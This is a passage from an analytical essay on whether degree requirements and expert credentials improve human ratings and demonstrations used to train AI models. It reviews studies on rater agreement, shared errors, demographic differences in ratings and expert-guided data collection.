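Agreement figures are much higher for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones. They report 0.894 for science and mathematics answers, whose raters needed a relevant degree, and 0.896 for general answers, whose raters didn't. At first glance, the degree requirement made almost no difference to agreement.

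However, the two groups rated different answers. If the science answers were harder to agree on, the degree could have helped without changing how the scores compare. Wang and colleagues also calculated these figures after removing outlying scores and the comparisons with the most disagreement.

This filter can produce high measured agreement in almost any pool of raters. Suppose three raters don't read the answers and pick at random from the six possible scores (-3 to 3, excluding zero). The filter would drop about 72% of their comparisons because the scores were more than two points apart, and their weighted kappa on the remaining 28% would be about 0.8. NVIDIA's raters were surely much better than this, but a careful pool and a fairly careless one could both score close to 0.9 after such a filter, so we can't tell from these figures whether the degree helped.

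### Physicians judging health answers

HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, has far more expert judgements than most datasets. Physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

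The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and they said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians' kappa is only about 0.36.

Looking for better physicians probably wouldn't reduce the disagreement much. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records, the share of split cases fell by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians judging cases in their own specialty didn't agree more either, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had received.

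Physicians split about twice as often when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context (28.0% of cases) as when it had no such problem (13.2%). When the information was complete but medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4% of cases, barely above the 13.2%. If a question about a dose doesn't mention the patient's age, one physician may picture an adult and another a child. Selecting physicians from more prestigious medical schools wouldn't solve this, but adding the age to the question might.

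Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is still unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreements might come from physicians who would have answered differently on another day.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Personal standards mattered much more in a study of mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

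Their ratings still had very low reliability, between 0.087 and 0.295 depending on which quality they were rating. Reliability here is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than differences between the raters or random error. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed especially strongly about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could cost lives. On answers about suicidal thoughts, the average rating was 0.598 points from the group's mean on a five-point scale, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. (Answers about hallucinations were marginally worse, at 0.602.)

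Reliability was lowest for ratings of whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for this, including nearly all of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed these differences to clinical philosophy. One began by asking of each answer, "could this hurt someone?" and rated those that passed fairly generously. Another worried about safe replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The strictest stressed that an AI model doesn't know a user's culture or circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only to answers that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional.

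Averaging experts' ratings hides their disagreements and the reasons for them. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 because it suggests professional help, and another gives it a 2 because it never mentions that it came from an AI, the average is 3, which reflects neither standard.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because the psychiatrists understood the scales but disagreed about what good care is. This seems right for questions such as how much risk to accept when someone mentions suicide. But a company could decide in advance whether a chatbot must state that it isn't a professional. If the instructions required the statement, all three psychiatrists could check for it. In Coyne's terms, they would then be extending someone else's decision, which wouldn't require a medical licence.

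Preference data may also be more reliable than these results suggest. Suppose one psychiatrist scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 3 and 2. They disagree about both scores but prefer the same answer. All the answers also came from four recent models, and if most were similar in quality, the raters had little real variation to detect.

The study had only three psychiatrists and no lay comparison group, so it doesn't show that psychiatrists are less consistent than other people, or that laypeople could replace them. Clinicians may often disagree with each other and still catch dangers that others miss. In the 2024 study of dietitians and psychologists, for example, one psychologist objected to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The AI judge in that study often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice like this.

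### A standard that experts share

Experts in other fields agree much more. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), Okabe, Kishida and colleagues asked ten researchers in materials science or physics to judge the same 200 pairs of crystals. They looked at diagrams of the energies electrons can have in each crystal and chose the crystal with the flatter band near a certain energy, because flat bands can be a sign of unusual magnetism or superconductivity. On average, two researchers chose the same crystal 86.5% of the time.

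Okabe and colleagues also scored flatness with a formula. The researchers' majority choice matched the formula's on 83% of the pairs where both picked a winner. The disagreements on the other 17% could be mistakes or signs of a standard that the formula missed.

If two people each independently depart from the formula on 20% of pairs, they should disagree on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. If they disagree less often, they tend to depart from the formula on the same pairs. Of the 45 pairings of the ten researchers, 44 disagreed less often than independence would predict.

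This could also happen if some diagrams are confusing and everyone makes mistakes on the same ones. To test this, Okabe and colleagues simulated researchers who found the same diagrams difficult but had no shared standard. After the team adjusted for the formula's measure of difficulty, the simulated researchers disagreed 3.6 percentage points less often than independent errors would predict. The real researchers disagreed 7.5 points less often, and none of the 400 simulations reached that figure.

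This is good evidence that the experts shared a standard. The formula counted a band only if it stayed close to the chosen energy across at least half of the diagram, but the experts also favoured bands that were flat over a shorter stretch. By making comparisons, they taught a model this preference without having to put it into words, which led the model to known materials that the formula would have rejected. If experts often have knowledge like this, it is a real advantage of hiring them.

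Nobody asked the experts to write down their standard, so it is less clear that they couldn't, as Okabe and colleagues claim. The instructions for a larger set of comparisons also told experts to look for a wide flat region, ideally separate from other bands, so part of the shared standard may have come from them.

It's also unclear whether someone needs training in physics to apply the standard, because this study had no lay group either. However, the researchers gave the same images and question to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose AI model. On the 27 pairs where the experts' majority and the formula disagreed, GPT-5.4's answer matched the experts' majority 25 times. The model may have learned some physics from its training data, or the standard may be fairly easy to see in the pictures. Asking a few non-physicists to judge the same 200 pairs would help to separate these explanations.

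There is somewhat better evidence that experts struggle to describe their own standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to explain how they assigned scores. The researchers then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the background information made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their explanations after the original scoring, so they may have described what they thought they should have done. But the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were wrong, because the method of adjusting the model may have been poor at using written rules.

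### Experts and crowds on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) includes ratings from both experts and crowdworkers, unlike the studies of psychiatrists and materials researchers. The experts were two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They used 21 measures that crowdworkers had also used to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help.

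The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts but only 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its detailed results support 0.33.) The experts agreed most about things visible in the text, such as whether the helper asked questions or gave advice, and less about whether the helper had shown understanding.

The crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. In one set of conversations, 48% of the replies that the experts considered dismissive seemed to at least one crowdworker to validate the person's feelings or show understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. For example, when someone shares a painful experience and is told that everybody wishes things were different, an expert may notice that the reply brushes the experience aside, while a crowdworker may give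 the helper credit for trying.

This is the strongest case here for using experts on a subjective task. It shows that people can agree reasonably well about something as vague as empathy, and that the hour of training given to crowdworkers on one of the datasets wasn't enough for them to match the experts. But all three experts co-authored the study and two had trained together, so they probably agreed more than three experts with no such ties would.

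An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Jha found the opposite, but Kumar and colleagues had given the model a description of good empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored. An AI judge's ratings may be closer to those of whichever group wrote its instructions.

Kumar and colleagues could also compare ratings with something close to a correct answer. In one dataset, raters estimated how far a reply would make the person with the problem feel understood, accepted or cared for, and that person had reported how the reply made them feel. On six of this dataset's nine measures, the crowd's ratings were closer to the person's own than the experts' were, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

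The experts were more consistent but worse at predicting how the recipients said they felt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have given high scores out of politeness, which would make their scores look more alike. Weighted kappa also falls when one group scores consistently lower than another, so the experts might have ranked the replies much as the recipients did and still have had a low kappa with them. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among experts as accuracy. A company that wants its chatbot to follow the principles of good supportive communication should probably hire people like these three experts, but the recipient is the best person to ask whether a reply made them feel understood.

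## How selection by education narrows the range of views

A degree requirement can make a rater pool more uniform in two ways. People with similar training may make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of asking several of them. They may also want different things from an AI model than other people do, so a model trained on their judgements may suit them better than it suits everyone else. Both can happen even if every graduate in the pool is a more careful rater than the average applicant.

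### Mistakes that raters share

Companies often average several raters' scores so that individual errors cancel out. This works for errors that vary from person to person, but not for errors that everyone makes. Suppose each rater's error has a variance of σ² (the square of the standard deviation, σ), and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The average of n raters then has:

error variance = σ²[ρ + (1 - ρ)/n]

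Adding raters shrinks (1 - ρ)/n towards zero but doesn't change ρ, the correlation between their errors. Using five raters instead of one cuts the error variance to a fifth if ρ is 0, but doesn't reduce it at all if ρ is 1, because they all make the same errors.

In this invented example, the raters in the selective pool are individually more accurate but share more of their mistakes:

| Raters per answer | Error variance, selective pool (σ = 0.8, ρ = 0.4) | Error variance, broad pool (σ = 1, ρ = 0.1) |
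|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Very many | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The selective pool is much better with one rater, but the broad pool becomes better once there are four. Both cases occur in real projects. OpenAI had one contractor label most of InstructGPT's comparisons, while NVIDIA had three to five raters score each of its comparisons.

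Counting the raters per comparison understates the problem, because a reward model learns from patterns across many comparisons. If everyone in a pool overrates formal prose, ten thousand comparisons with one rater each will train the model to overrate it too, whereas one person's unusual mistakes will mostly average out. For shared biases like this, the bottom row of the table better indicates the size of the problem.

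All of this depends on ρ. If the selective pool's ρ were below about 0.3, that pool would still do better with five raters. It's not obvious that graduates share more mistakes than other people do. Many laypeople believe the same false news stories, and the online workers in DellaVigna and Pope's study tended to make the same error of guessing too low. On questions that require specialist knowledge, the broad pool could easily have the higher ρ.

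So a company has to measure ρ in each pool, using questions with known answers and several raters per question. Suppose each rater is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, two raters would both be wrong on 4% of questions. If two raters from the pool are both wrong on 10%, ρ is (0.10 - 0.04)/(0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.38.

Okabe and colleagues' study of ten researchers who compared crystals gives a very rough estimate of ρ for experts. Two researchers disagreed on an average of 13.5% of crystal pairs. If their departures from the flatness formula had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 21%. This implies a ρ of about 1 - 13.5/21, or 0.36. But the formula was an imperfect answer key, so some of the departures were probably good judgement. The study also had no lay group, so it can't show whether experts share more errors than other people.

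Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for ρ, because it rises both when raters are accurate and when they share mistakes. If the true quality of the answers in the invented example has a variance of 1, two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.77 in the selective pool and 0.55 in the broad one. The intraclass correlation, which James describes, can estimate how reliable an average of several raters is. For five raters it would be 0.94 in the selective pool and 0.86 in the broad one. The selective pool's figure is higher even though its average is further from the truth, because the measure counts shared mistakes as real differences between answers.

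### Does diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem solvers who searched for the highest of many numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver could jump ahead by a few fixed distances and moved whenever a jump led to a higher number. When one solver got stuck, another continued from the same place. Randomly chosen groups tended to do better than groups of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers used similar jumps and got stuck in similar places.

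Hong and Page also proved a theorem that gives conditions under which a random group beats a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem has little content because its assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion. With a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of one solver. The theorem also assumes that someone in the pool can improve any solution that isn't the best possible. A large enough random group will therefore include the people it needs to reach the best solution, while the copies all get stuck at the same solutions. Thompson also objected to treating the quantities in such a model as if they were human qualities.

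This criticism seems right, so a company can't use the theorem to decide whom to hire. The mechanism in the simulation could still matter for rating, but only if raters can build on what others notice.

Suppose AI answers contain twelve kinds of factual mistake. Three raters with the same training each spot the same six kinds. Three weaker raters with different training each spot only four, but together they cover all twelve. If one rater can reject an answer by pointing to the mistake, the mixed group catches every kind and the similarly trained group catches half. If the company takes a majority vote, the similarly trained group still catches its six kinds, but the mixed group can't count on catching any, because two of its three raters miss each kind. A company that hires a varied pool and then discards minority judgements may therefore end up with weaker raters and lose the wider coverage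 they could have provided.

### Does education predict how people rate?

Shared mistakes are a problem even when everyone wants the same thing from a model. A degree requirement could also change whose values the model learns, but only if people with different levels of education rate differently.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, present POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements and pieces of writing by 1,484 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and matched them to the US population by sex, age and race. Some participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were, others rated how polite emails were, and others answered reading comprehension questions by highlighting part of a text. The table gives the difference between each group and the comparison group in brackets, after adjusting for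 the other characteristics and for the item. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Group | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree (high school) | -0.02 | -0.15* | +0.03 |
| Graduate degree (high school) | +0.05 | -0.14* | +0.06* |
| Black (Asian) | +0.18* | +0.19* | -0.09* |
| White (Asian) | -0.10* | +0.06* | -0.06* |
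| Aged 50 to 54 (18 to 25) | -0.14* | +0.31* | +0.12* |
| Aged 60 to 64 (18 to 25) | +0.31* | +0.25* | 0.00 |
| Women (men) | -0.02 | -0.04* | -0.03* |

People with more education rated the same emails as slightly less polite. This gap was larger than the one between men and women but smaller than the largest gaps by race and age. Education made no clear difference to ratings of offensiveness. People with graduate degrees also did a bit better at reading comprehension, which is one reason to select raters by credentials, since careful reading is a large part of rating.

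The politeness gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. If people's ratings of an email have a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.14 between two equally large groups explains only about 0.5% of the variation. Knowing whether someone went to college is therefore almost useless for predicting how they will rate a given email. But a small gap can still matter in a large dataset, because averaging over many people cancels out individual differences and leaves the gap between groups.

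The significance tests probably overstate the evidence for differences between groups, because Pei and Jurgens adjusted for differences between items but not between individual raters. Fifty ratings from one strict person therefore counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence. If a fifth of the remaining variation came from raters' personal strictness, the standard errors should be about 3.3 times as large. The politeness gap between college and high-school raters would still be significant, but the gap between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness wouldn't be.

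Education mattered more in a study of fairness. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The odds of accepting the deletion of only one comment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high school education as for people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 0.56 times as high for people who hadn't finished high school.

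If 30% of graduates accept different treatment, these ratios imply that about 25% of people with a high school education and 19% of people without one do. The education gap was at least as large as the gap between older and younger participants (0.85) or between independents and Democrats (0.81). People's own opinions did not differ significantly by gender or race. But the researchers deliberately chose pairs that people disagree on, so the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary material.

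Lerner and colleagues also asked people to predict how the average American would answer, and the education gap remained. The odds ratio for people with a high school education was 0.72, slightly further from 1 than for their own opinions. This suggests that asking a pool of graduate raters to judge as the public would might not remove the gap. People mostly assumed that others agreed with them. Their own answer matched their prediction between 73% and 90% of the time, depending on the group.

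Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, trained classifiers to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled. They trained one set of classifiers on labels from people with at most a high school education and another on labels from people with more education, using the same comments for both. They then scored the classifiers on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

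On labels from a mixture of both groups, the classifiers trained by less educated people scored 0.87 and the others 0.84. The gap was larger than those for age and gender but smaller than the one for first language:

| Split | Difference in average F1 |
|---|---|
| Native or non-native English speakers | 0.052 |
| High school or less, or more education | 0.034 |
| Over or under 30 | 0.020 |
| Men or women | 0.009 |

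The classifiers trained by less educated people were better at predicting both groups' labels, including those of the more educated people (0.86 against 0.83). This would be unexpected if each group had simply taught the classifiers its own view. Perhaps the less educated people's labels were easier to learn from. The two education groups also had almost equal internal agreement (0.49 and 0.48, corrected for chance), so the more educated raters weren't noticeably more alike. However, a "top 50 college" filter is far narrower than this split and might produce a more uniform group.

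### Profession and country

Two other well-known datasets are often cited as evidence that the choice of raters matters, but their main results concern other characteristics.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the judgements of the 104 who seemed careful. They balanced recruitment by ethnicity and age and recorded gender, but don't report education. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

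Such a lopsided split is unlikely to be chance. But these experts write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so the gap may come from their job more than from their education. The gap also depends on how the researchers counted the crowd's votes. They used the majority label, so a conversation that 45% of the crowd considered unsafe was still labeled "safe". A company that counted 30% as a warning would find fewer cases that only the experts had flagged.

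*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models they talked to. Where people lived made a clear difference to which models they liked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

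The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people, found the model those people rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to get a model they liked less. When only White Americans chose, the average American seemed to like the result slightly more than when a representative group chose, but Americans who weren't White liked it less, a loss that an average rating can hide.

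Kirk and colleagues recorded participants' education, but the narrow groups in this simulation were men, White people and people aged 45 or over. Running the same simulation with 100 graduates would take little effort and would test fairly directly how a degree requirement affects people without degrees. A representative pool wouldn't satisfy everyone either, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the models shown.

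### Whose opinions models have matched

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined which groups' opinions finished models resemble. It compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The alignment score is based on how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and half of a group chooses "a great deal" and half "a fair amount". If a model always chooses "a fair amount", half of its answers would have to move one step, an average of 0.5 steps. The largest possible distance is three steps, so alignment is 1 - 0.5/3, or 0.83.

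Models tuned with human feedback matched liberal, educated and wealthy people relatively better than untuned models did. In one political comparison, though, the tuned model matched both liberals and conservatives less well, and its alignment fell less with liberals. OpenAI's untuned davinci model had alignment of 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while the figures for text-davinci-003, which was tuned with human feedback, were 0.721 and 0.683. The relative shift therefore needs careful reading as evidence of the effect of educated raters.

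One reason is that text-davinci-003 often gave the same answer nearly every time. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is more uniform than the views of almost any group of people. The models are also old, and the study can't separate the raters' influence from that of the developers' instructions or the training text.

A follow-up, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025), pointed in the opposite direction. It tested seven openly available reward models, partly on the same survey questions, by having them score each possible answer. Their scores best matched the views of people from the American South with less formal education.

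The reward models also ranked education groups less consistently than income groups or political parties. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.42 for education groups, compared with 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties. So it would be a mistake to say that human feedback generally moves models toward the views of graduates, or toward those of people without degrees.

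The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of demographic group. Alignment with all the participants in PRISM ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. Part of this difference might reflect how far apart each model scores the answers. Yang converted the scores into percentages, so two scores 0.1 apart become 52% and 48%, while two scores 5 apart become 99% and 1%. On a question that divides the public evenly, a model that gives the answers similar scores will match people better.

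### From graduates' views to the model's behaviour

For several reasons, selecting graduates as raters may shift the model little or not at all, even if graduates hold different views from other people.

Graduates may be stricter than other raters and still prefer the same answers. If they are stricter by a constant amount, the difference disappears when raters compare two answers. The politeness gap in POPQUORN could be entirely a difference in strictness, because Pei and Jurgens measured average differences in ratings and not differences in how people rank the emails. Strictness matters much more when raters label single answers as safe or unsafe, since a stricter pool will label more of them unsafe.

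Even when graduates and non-graduates differ in how often they prefer an answer, the same answer often wins in both groups. If 80% of non-graduates and 70% of graduates prefer answer A, A wins in any mixture of the two. A reward model trained only on graduates' ratings would learn a smaller gap between the answers, but it would still rank A first. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the winner depends on the share of graduates among the raters. A degree requirement should therefore have its largest effect on questions that divide people almost evenly, which include many political and moral ones.

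The effect of requiring a degree also depends on who would have done the work otherwise. If a company already picks raters who agree with its designers, the requirement may change the range of views very little.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that a rater pool's make-up can change a language model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained versions of seven language models on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared.

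| Groups compared | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness 4.9 percentage points higher |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity 3.5 points lower |

These effects are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Using majority votes instead of the full set of ratings made that reduction 8.4 points smaller, which is also a larger effect than gender had.

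The results also don't show that each group got a model it liked better. GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, scored the trained models' answers, so "more emotionally aware" means more aware by that model's standard. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did. If they wanted something different from the answers, and weren't just more lenient, a single AI judge could easily miss it. Ali and colleagues could have tested this by asking people from each group to compare the finished models.

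None of the groups was defined by education, so the size of its effect on a language model remains a guess. Suppose that training only on graduates' feedback instead of only on non-graduates' also made a difference of 5 points, and that the effect grew in proportion to the share of graduates. A degree requirement that raised that share from 90% to 100% would then change the model by about half a point, while one that raised it from 35% to 100% would change it by more than 3 points.

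### Open crowds, quotas and knowledge

About 90% of InstructGPT's raters were graduates, even though a degree was not required. This is the best reply to the complaint that credentials make a pool unrepresentative, because a pool chosen without a degree requirement may be almost as unrepresentative.

In the made-up country from earlier, where 35% of adults have a degree, an all-graduate pool would report 70% approval of an output when the true figure is 50.5%. An open pool in which 90% are graduates would still report 67%, so dropping the degree requirement would remove only 3 of the 19.5 points of error.

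Open pools are skewed in other ways too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites earlier research that found Anthropic's crowdworkers were largely White. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, has too few speakers of African American English. It also cites a finding that experts and crowdworkers show similar biases when they label hate speech, so replacing one group with the other may not help.

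Quotas can fix some of this, but only for the characteristics they cover. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, but PRISM as a whole was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Pei and Jurgens didn't match their sample on education either. A company that wants to keep the views of people without degrees needs a quota for education.

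The company should also fill its quota of raters without degrees when it recruits, because giving extra weight to the few it already has makes the results very noisy. If 10 of 100 raters lack a degree and the company weights them up to 65% of the total, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 23 equally weighted raters.

A company can use quotas and still require knowledge by setting a subject test and filling each group's places from the people who pass. It has to test more people when few in a group pass. If 60% of graduates and 10% of other people would pass, for example, it would have to test about 710 people to find 35 graduates and 65 non-graduates, compared with about 170 to find 100 graduates. The extra testing seems worthwhile for questions on which people's values differ and some knowledge is necessary, such as how strongly a chatbot should warn users about a drug's side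 effects.

When raters judge the correct dose of a drug, there is little reason to pay for a representative pool, though including raters with different training could still reduce shared mistakes. But when raters are supposed to settle a question on the public's behalf, as in Coyne's authority role, even a fair knowledge test is a problem, because the non-graduates who pass it may think more like graduates than like the people they are supposed to represent.

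## Written examples and grading rubrics: does it matter who writes them?

Someone who knows nothing about a drug has a 50% chance of picking the better of two answers about it, but almost no chance of writing a correct answer without looking anything up. So subject knowledge, and perhaps the credentials that signal it, could matter more for raters who write than for raters who compare answers. Raters who write mainly produce demonstrations for a system to imitate, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring the system's own answers.

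### How a model learns from a written answer

To train on a demonstration, engineers give the model a prompt and make it predict each word of the writer's answer from the words before it:

penalty for a word = -log(probability the model gave to that word)

Suppose a writer begins an answer with "Great question!" and the model gives "Great" a probability of 5%. The penalty is 3.0, and training makes the model more likely to begin that way. If the writer gives the wrong dose of a drug, training makes the wrong dose more likely too. The same formula applies to the facts the company is paying for and to the writer's mistakes and favourite phrases. Most pipelines also discard the rater's identity before training, according to *REALM*, so they can't give less weight to an unreliable writer.

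How often a model repeats one writer's habit depends partly on how many people write its demonstrations. Suppose ten people each write 100 demonstrations, and one of them always ends by telling the user to consult a professional. If the model copies this habit at the same rate, it will end 10% of its answers that way. If only one of 100 writers had the habit, it would be 1%. A strict entry requirement can make the problem worse if it leaves only a few writers. Hiring more people won't help if they all learned the habit from the same training, as lawyers may have learned to hedge.

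Developers now get many demonstrations from AI models. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports that developers often have a model imitate a stronger one or learn from its own output because collecting expert examples by hand is slow and costly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers often used answers from its earlier versions. People therefore write less of the text, but an earlier version can still pass on habits it learned from human writers.

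### Learning the writer instead of the task

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that crowdworkers wrote. Often, a few people wrote most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

The researchers first gave a model the ID number of each question's writer, which raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. An ID number contains no information about science, so it could help only if the writers had predictable habits.

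They then tested the model on questions written by five people whose work was not in its training data. Across five such groups of writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on randomly selected questions. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

Some of these people might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training set, repeating this for each dataset's most productive writers. If the examples were only hard, training on some of them shouldn't have helped much with the rest. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets. It barely changed in the largest, where 380 people had written more than 400,000 examples.

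These figures show that a dataset can have dozens of writers and still depend heavily on a few. Better-educated writers wouldn't fix that unless the company also limited how much each person wrote. The figures don't measure how strongly a modern assistant picks up writers' habits, because the researchers used BERT, a small model by today's standards, to choose answers rather than write them.

### A thousand careful examples

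In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on only 1,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples, and rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still often cited for the claim that a small, carefully prepared set of demonstrations can be enough.

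Zhou and colleagues argue that a model gets almost all its knowledge from its initial training on ordinary text, and that demonstrations mainly teach it style and format. If this is right, a chemist's knowledge adds little to a demonstration when the model already understands the chemistry. But the people who set the style have a lot of influence. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a deliberately uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Adding just 30 handwritten conversations made the model much better at long exchanges.

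The researchers also didn't select the other writers by credential. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and 200 articles from wikiHow, a how-to site anyone can contribute to. The wikiHow articles were so long that they made up about half of all the answer text, while the researchers' own answers made up about a tenth.

The researchers kept Stack Exchange answers that had a score of at least 10 from users' votes, were neither very short nor very long, and weren't in the first person. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, filtering for quality and style raised the trained model's average helpfulness, as judged by ChatGPT, by about half a point on a six-point scale. This is evidence that selecting good answers helps, and a company can do that without knowing the writers' education.

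### Experts who guide other writers

A company can also have experts supervise cheaper writers. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested this in a randomised trial where crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions about short texts. One group only wrote questions. Two others completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, after which the best writers received feedback and continued. Experts in language research graded the practice questions for one of these two groups, while crowdworkers took over most of the grading for the other after the first round.

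The aim was to get questions that are clear to people but hard for models. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, people outscored the RoBERTa model by 13.9 points in the expert-graded group, 9.7 points in the crowd-graded group and 7.0 points in the group with no training. The experts' grades were also much more consistent than the crowdworkers' (0.65 against 0.33, corrected for chance).

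However, the first two of those gaps come from fewer than 300 questions each. On the full sets, RoBERTa answered 81.3% of questions correctly in the expert-graded group, 81.8% in the crowd-graded group and 88.8% in the untrained group. The evidence that training and selecting writers produces harder questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that experts need to do most of the grading.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) used experts to find habits in crowdworkers' writing. The crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If most people write false statements by adding "not", a model can learn to label a statement false by looking for "not", without understanding either sentence.

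Five researchers with graduate training in linguistics looked for such patterns after each weekly round. They banned the words that most gave away the label and paid small bonuses for less predictable sentences. Models scored about 5 points lower on the resulting examples and were worse at guessing the label from the crowdworker's statement alone. The linguists' involvement raised the cost per example by 31%. Letting crowdworkers chat with them raised it by 58.5% but brought no measurable further benefit.

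In both studies, the expert-guided examples made harder tests but didn't clearly train better models. Nangia and colleagues had only about 1,500 questions per group, which may have been too few to show a benefit. The experts never wrote the examples themselves, so the results can't show whether a company should pay experts to write them.

### Writers from selective programmes

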